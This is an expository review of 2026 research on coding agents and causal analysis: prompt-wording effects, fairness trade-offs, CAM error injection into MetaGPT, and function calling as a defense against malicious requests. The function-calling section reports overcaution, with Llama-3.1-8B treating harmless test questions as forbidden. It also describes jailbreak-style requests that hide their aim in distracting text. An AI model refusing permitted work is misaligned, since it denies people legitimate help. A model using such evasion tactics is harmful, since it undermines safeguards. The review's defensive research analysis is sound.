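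Wording can still affect how much work an agent does. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests of instructions that call for more effort, such as considering multiple approaches. All four phrasings of each such instruction increased the amount of reasoning on all three models, while irrelevant text of the same length had almost no effect. The size of the increase depended on the phrasing. A concise request for multiple approaches tripled the amount of reasoning, and a wordy one multiplied it by 6.7. These results concern how much the agents reasoned, though, and more reasoning doesn't necessarily produce better code.

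Small average effects can also hide large effects on individual problems. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on prompts they had made worse by using vaguer words, deleting a requirement or adding typos. On HumanEval, whose problems have short descriptions, for every 100 programs that went from passing to failing, 40 went from failing to passing. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems also come with explicit constraints, formats and worked examples, 99 went from failing to passing for every 100 that went the other way, so the average effect was close to zero.

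One LiveCodeBench problem was to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Deleting the upper limit on road lengths led a model to the right algorithm. Akli and colleagues think the model had associated the limit and a warning about large numbers with a different solution.

Random variation between runs would also produce equal numbers of gains and losses. But the researchers found 69 LiveCodeBench problems on which the worse prompts consistently helped several models, which is harder to explain by chance. If they are right, general advice about wording will be of limited use, because whether a change helps or hurts depends on the problem.

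*From Failing to Passing* (2026) tries to use this sensitivity, much as the HKUST group did with its genetic search. It looks for rewrites that turn failing programs into passing ones, and cites earlier work in which ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete descriptions lowered accuracy by 20–40%.

Automatic rewriting can also make generated code worse. Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, gave GPT-4o five versions of the 164 HumanEval problems and ran each problem ten times. Converting the prompts to structured formats such as JSON had little effect on the pass rate. When a Mistral model rewrote the descriptions to improve them, the code passed its tests significantly less often and didn't improve significantly on any other measure. The rewriting may have removed or changed something the tests required, although Thureck and colleagues describe the versions as identical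 in meaning.

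## The group's causal studies of neural networks, function calling and coding agents

Many of the prompt study's weaknesses come from learning its causal graph from data. In other settings, researchers can change the supposed cause directly and observe the effect, for example by skipping a layer of a neural network or replacing what one coding agent passes to the next. Wang's group did this in its 2025 and 2026 studies of language models, after earlier work that relied more on learned graphs.

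### Earlier work on testing, fairness and causal discovery

At ICSE 2023, a software engineering conference, the group presented a way to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a neural network. Older measures are based on which neurons, layers or paths the tests activate. The new one treats neurons as causes and effects of one another, and a test set scores higher when it triggers new causal relations between them. It outperformed the older measures in the group's experiments. The work became the first part of Ji's thesis, and Ji has made the code public in *DL_CC*.

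Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, studied 12 methods for making a model's predictions fairer. They treated the methods as causes and measures of accuracy, fairness and resistance to attack as effects. They looked for trade-offs, where a method improves one measure and worsens another, and traced them to variables that affect both. Measures taken on the training data were a cause 190 times, compared with 38 times for measures on the test data and 29 for properties of the dataset.

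The fairness study used DiBS, the same search algorithm as the prompt study, and its results are a reason to be cautious about both studies. It produced six graphs, one for each of two sensitive attributes (such as sex and race) in three datasets. The graphs had 138 arrows on average, but only 14 appeared in all six. Two graphs from the same dataset overlapped by only 30% to 50%. Some of these differences may be real, because fairness between the sexes needn't work like fairness between races. But six doctoral students who reviewed parts of the graphs rejected only about 2% to 10% of the arrows. Their approval is weak evidence that any particular arrow is right, because they accepted nearly every arrow they reviewed even though the graphs were very different.

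*Enabling Runtime Verification of Causal Discovery Algorithms with Automated Conditional Independence Reasoning* (Ma, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that catches some errors while an algorithm is still searching for a causal graph. Many such algorithms run a long series of statistical tests to determine whether two variables are independent given the values of certain others. With limited data, some tests give wrong results, and the tool looks for results that contradict each other.

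Suppose tests show that a garden sprinkler runs independently of the rain, and that wet grass depends on both. A later test finds that rain and wet grass are independent once you know whether the sprinkler ran. These results can't all be right. If rain is independent of the sprinkler, and independent of wet grass once you know whether the sprinkler ran, then rain and wet grass must be independent, which contradicts the earlier finding that wet grass depends on rain.

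In experiments, the tool found wrong test results, and its shortcuts avoided over 90% of the slow logical calculations the checks would otherwise need. It can also skip a test whose answer follows from earlier results, which limits access to private data. But it can miss errors, because a set of answers can be consistent and still wrong. It also couldn't be used directly in the prompt study, because DiBS scores whole graphs instead of running a series of independence tests.

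### Function calling

In function calling, a developer describes some functions to a language model, and the model can reply with a structured call to one of them instead of free text. Developers mostly use this to let models search databases or run calculations. In *Digging Into the Internal*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) noticed that function calling can also make models follow instructions more reliably, and tested this on detecting malicious requests.

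The researchers wrote 12 rules against things like malware, fraud and unauthorized legal advice. In the ordinary version, the rules were part of the developer's instructions to the model, and in the function-calling version, they were functions for the model to call when it received a forbidden request.

To see what function calling changes inside a model, the researchers intervened on its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. They skipped one layer at a time by passing the previous layer's output straight to the next one. The effect of a layer is then

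average over inputs i of ‖M(i) − M′(i)‖

where M(i) is the list of scores that the intact model gives to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), M′(i) is the same list with the layer skipped, and the bars stand for the distance between the two. No graph has to be learned here, because the model's architecture already determines which layer feeds into which.

They used the same distance to study the request. Removing a single token usually has little effect, so they replaced whole clauses with hyphens and measured how much the scores changed.

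Function calling changed the layers' average effects 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as ordinary prompting did, with both compared against a model that had no instructions. Ji and colleagues say this explains why function calling detects more malicious requests, but their choice of inputs undermines the explanation. For each model, they picked 100 requests that function calling caught and prompting missed, so the two methods were already producing different outputs. A structured call also looks very different from a prose reply, and that alone could change how much each layer matters.

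The clause experiment comes closer to an explanation. Requests designed to get round a model's safeguards often hide their real aim in distracting text. With function calling, the correlation between a clause's closeness to the real aim and its effect on the output rose from about 0.47–0.53 to 0.55–0.59. The increase is modest, though, and the comparison seems to be with models that had no instructions, so ordinary prompting might have had the same effect.

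The paper's headline result is that function calling improved detection by about 135% on average over ordinary prompting. These are the detection rates behind it:

| Model | No instructions | Ordinary prompting | Function calling | Relative gain over prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 87.0% | 99.4% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0% | 81.3% | 98.3% | 21% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 5.3% | 14.4% | 84.9% | 490% |
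| Mistral-22B | 8.3% | 59.2% | 68.2% | 15% |

The 135% is the average of the last column, and almost all of it comes from Hermes, which did very badly with ordinary prompting. The average gain for the other three models is 17%. Averaging the detection rates first gives a rise from 60% to 88%, or a gain of 45%.

Detection also lowered some models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 44% without instructions, 22% with ordinary prompting and 15% with function calling. The model was probably treating harmless questions as forbidden, since the rules cover legal, financial and health advice and the test includes questions in those areas. Hermes and Mistral lost less than two points with function calling. The method therefore looks most useful for Hermes, which made a very large gain in detection with almost no loss on MMLU-Pro.

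The study probably appeared in final form at ISSTA 2026 as *Function Calling as a Flexible LLM Defense Add-On*. HKUST's list of Wang's publications gives that paper the same six authors plus Juergen Rahmel, but doesn't connect it to the preprint. The new title emphasizes the defense and no longer mentions the causal analysis.

### Putting errors into a coding system

Lyu and colleagues intervened directly on multi-agent coding systems. Their main test case was MetaGPT, which imitates a software company. Agents with roles such as product manager analyze the request and design the program, and the system then writes and revises the code. An intermediate output is what one agent passes to the next.

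In a preliminary study, the researchers examined 100 incorrect programs written by MetaGPT and traced 83 of the failures to flawed intermediate outputs. Correcting those outputs by hand fixed 78 of the 83. The researchers also tested whether three models could find the flawed output automatically, and the best, GPT-4o, identified it in only 41% of cases.

Their framework, CAM, divides the intermediate outputs into 12 features. Three specify the task, four analyze it, two describe the design and three deal with dependencies such as software packages. The causal graph follows the system's workflow, with arrows from one agent's features to those that later agents produce from them. Agents sometimes revise earlier work, which would create loops in the graph, so CAM uses only the final version of each feature.

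CAM starts with a problem that the system has already solved. A language model rewrites one or more features to contain a plausible error. CAM then replaces the original text with the rewritten version and reruns the rest of the system. If the new code fails its tests, the error caused the failure.

Comparing an original run with an altered one avoids most of the difficulties with the learned prompt graph. Both runs are attempts at the same problem, so its difficulty can't confound the comparison. The researchers know the direction of the effect because they made the change. They also don't have to assume that effects never cancel out, since they observe the result. CAM's search uses the graph mainly as a list of features, so a mistaken arrow would probably do little harm.

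Rerunning the system can also show whether an error would have broken a particular solution, which an average treatment effect can't. CAM is based on the theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of individual events. Roughly, a set of facts caused an outcome if the facts and the outcome both occurred, the outcome would have been different if the facts had been different, and no smaller set meets these two conditions. The second condition allows other variables to be held at their actual values. Random variation between runs could be mistaken for the effect of an error, so Lyu and colleagues set the models to their least random mode and checked that the rankings were stable over three runs.

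The results depend on the errors that the language model writes. The researchers inspected 100 of them and judged 99 to be coherent and realistic, but realistic errors can differ in severity. A wrong statement of the requirements describes a different program, so the code will almost always fail, while a wrong list of files may hardly matter when the program needs only one. CAM measures how much damage an error does, but not how often agents make it, so a feature that agents almost never get wrong could still rank as the most important.

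### The search and the responsibility score

For each solved problem, CAM looks for minimal sets of features, where errors in all the features at once break the solution but errors in only some of them don't. There are 1,585 ways to choose one to five of the 12 features, and each could require a full run of the system. Lyu and colleagues allowed at most 100 runs per problem.

The search tries single features first, then pairs, and so on up to sets of five. It skips any set that contains a smaller set already known to break the solution, because the larger set can't be minimal. It starts with the remaining sets whose errors seem likely to spread to the most other features. It moves on to the next size after ten attempts in a row without a failure.

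Another shortcut is less reliable. When an error in the requirements also changes the design and the package list but the code still passes, CAM skips some sets of the changed features because the run has already disturbed them. The search can therefore miss some minimal sets, since a change that spreads from an earlier error may be milder than an error written specifically for the design.

The responsibility score of a feature f combines the results:

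average over problems of [ sum of (1/|S|)² over the minimal sets S that contain f ]

Here |S| is the number of features in the set. A feature that breaks a solution on its own gets 1 for that problem, and a member of a pair gets (1/2)² = 1/4. If a feature breaks the solution to one problem on its own and the solution to another only as part of a pair, its score over the two problems is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625.

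The standard definition of responsibility would give each member of a pair 1/2. Lyu and colleagues square the fraction to give more weight to features that can break a solution alone, but adding up a feature's scores across sets can work against this. A feature that breaks a solution alone gets exactly 1, because it can't belong to any other minimal set for that problem, while a feature that breaks it only in pairs, but with any of five partners, gets 5 × 1/4 = 1.25. This probably makes little difference to the top of the ranking, because single features contributed 81.6% of the total score.

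### Which features mattered

Lyu and colleagues ran CAM on four collections of programming problems with three models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B), for a total of 12 settings. The table shows how many times each feature ranked in the top five, and how many of the minimal sets that included it had no other features.

| Feature | Category | Times in top five | Minimal sets with no other member |
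|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of the requirements | Specification | 12 | 97.1% |
| Data structures | Design | 12 | 53.9% |
| Implementation approach | Design | 10 | 65.7% |
| Natural language of the documents | Specification | 10 | 25.1% |
| Programming language | Specification | 8 | 21.2% |
| Analysis of the requirements | Analysis | 3 | 34.0% |
| Comparison with similar problems | Analysis | 3 | 28.2% |
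| Required packages | Dependency | 2 | 46.2% |
| Pool of requirements | Analysis | 0 | 63.6% |
| Breakdown of the logic | Analysis | 0 | 74.3% |
| List of files | Dependency | 0 | 55.9% |
| Knowledge shared between modules | Dependency | 0 | 65.6% |

The two top features are unsurprising. The high rank of the documents' natural language is odd, because writing a design in English or Chinese has no obvious bearing on whether the program works. The way the score adds up sets may partly explain this rank, since three quarters of the minimal sets containing the language feature also contained other features.

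To check CAM's rankings, two experienced programmers examined 15% of the problems in each setting and ranked the features without seeing CAM's results. Lyu and colleagues compared the combined rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of items in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in opposite orders. The values ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. Ignoring ties, this means CAM and the programmers disagreed on the order of three to eight of the 66 possible pairs of the 12 features. The overall rankings were therefore close, but this doesn't show that CAM and the programmers agreed about individual problems.

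The researchers highlight the programming language. In 78.8% of the minimal sets containing it, an error in this feature broke the solution only together with errors in other features. They conclude that outputs that each look correct can cause failures when they are incompatible, and that developers should check outputs against one another.

The experiment doesn't test whether the advice is good, though it may be, because CAM puts an error into every member of a set. The experiment shows that a system can recover from one error but fail when there are two. For example, if the language field wrongly asks for Java, an agent might still work out from the rest of the design that the program should be in Python, but an error in the design could remove that clue.

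The 78.8% is also a share of sets, not of problems. If an error in one feature breaks five solutions by itself, and breaks five other solutions only when paired with any one of four other errors, there are 5 single-error sets and 20 pairs. Combinations then make up 80% of the sets, even though the error was enough by itself in half of the problems.

Problem type also changed the rankings. Scores were more even across features on CodeContest, a collection of competitive programming problems, while the dependency features mattered more on CoderEval, which comes from real software projects. However, CAM can only study solved problems, and the systems solved about 10% of the CodeContest problems on average, so the CodeContest scores rest on a small and presumably easier part of the collection.

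All three models date from 2024. Lyu and colleagues repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, and again found that specification and design features mattered most. They got broadly similar results with Self-Collaboration, a coding system with a different structure. Current models are much stronger and might correct more of the errors, which would lower the scores of features that could break a solution on their own in the study.

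### Repairing, mixing and pruning

The best evidence that the rankings are useful comes from an attempt to repair failures. Lyu and colleagues took 18 failed problems from each of the 12 settings, 216 in all. They clarified the three highest-ranked features, added explanations to them, and reran the system, which fixed 73.6% of the failures. Doing the same to the three longest features fixed 39.4%, to the three earliest 36.6%, and to three random ones 27.8%.

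The rankings helped with unsolved problems here, which also partly answers the worry that CAM learns only from solved ones. But somebody who understands a problem and adds explanations to its requirements or design may be giving the system part of the solution, whereas a list of files can reveal much less of it. A harder test would compare CAM's choices with a simple rule, such as always improving the requirements, the data structures and the implementation approach. If the rule worked as well, developers wouldn't need the causal analysis.

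The second application combined two models. Design errors did more damage with DeepSeek-Coder than with GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers took as a sign that DeepSeek-Coder writes better designs. (It might only mean that DeepSeek-Coder follows a design more closely.) They gave the design stage to DeepSeek-Coder and everything else to GPT-4o-mini, and tested the combination on problems they hadn't used for the rankings.

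| Problems solved on the first attempt | GPT-4o-mini alone | DeepSeek-Coder alone | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 69.8% | 68.1% | 69.0% |
| CodeContest | 11.8% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| CoderEval | 34.8% | 33.0% | 36.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (easy problems) | 81.5% | 80.5% | 82.2% |

The reported gain of up to 7.3% is the relative improvement on CodeContest, which amounts to less than one extra problem solved per hundred. The researchers give no margins of error, and they didn't try the opposite assignment, with GPT-4o-mini writing the designs. The gains are too small to show that the rankings identified the right model for each stage.

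The third application was to save money by removing the lowest-ranked features. Removing four of them shortened the intermediate outputs by up to 33.6%. The largest reduction was with DeepSeek-Coder on CoderEval, where the number of problems solved also rose by a relative 5.9%. On the three easier collections, the number solved changed by between −3.1% and +7.7%. On CodeContest it fell by 9% to 18%, so even low-ranked features seem worth keeping for hard problems.

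The first version of the paper reported a saving of up to 66.8%. Reaching that figure required removing eight of the 12 features, and the system then solved 5.1% fewer problems.
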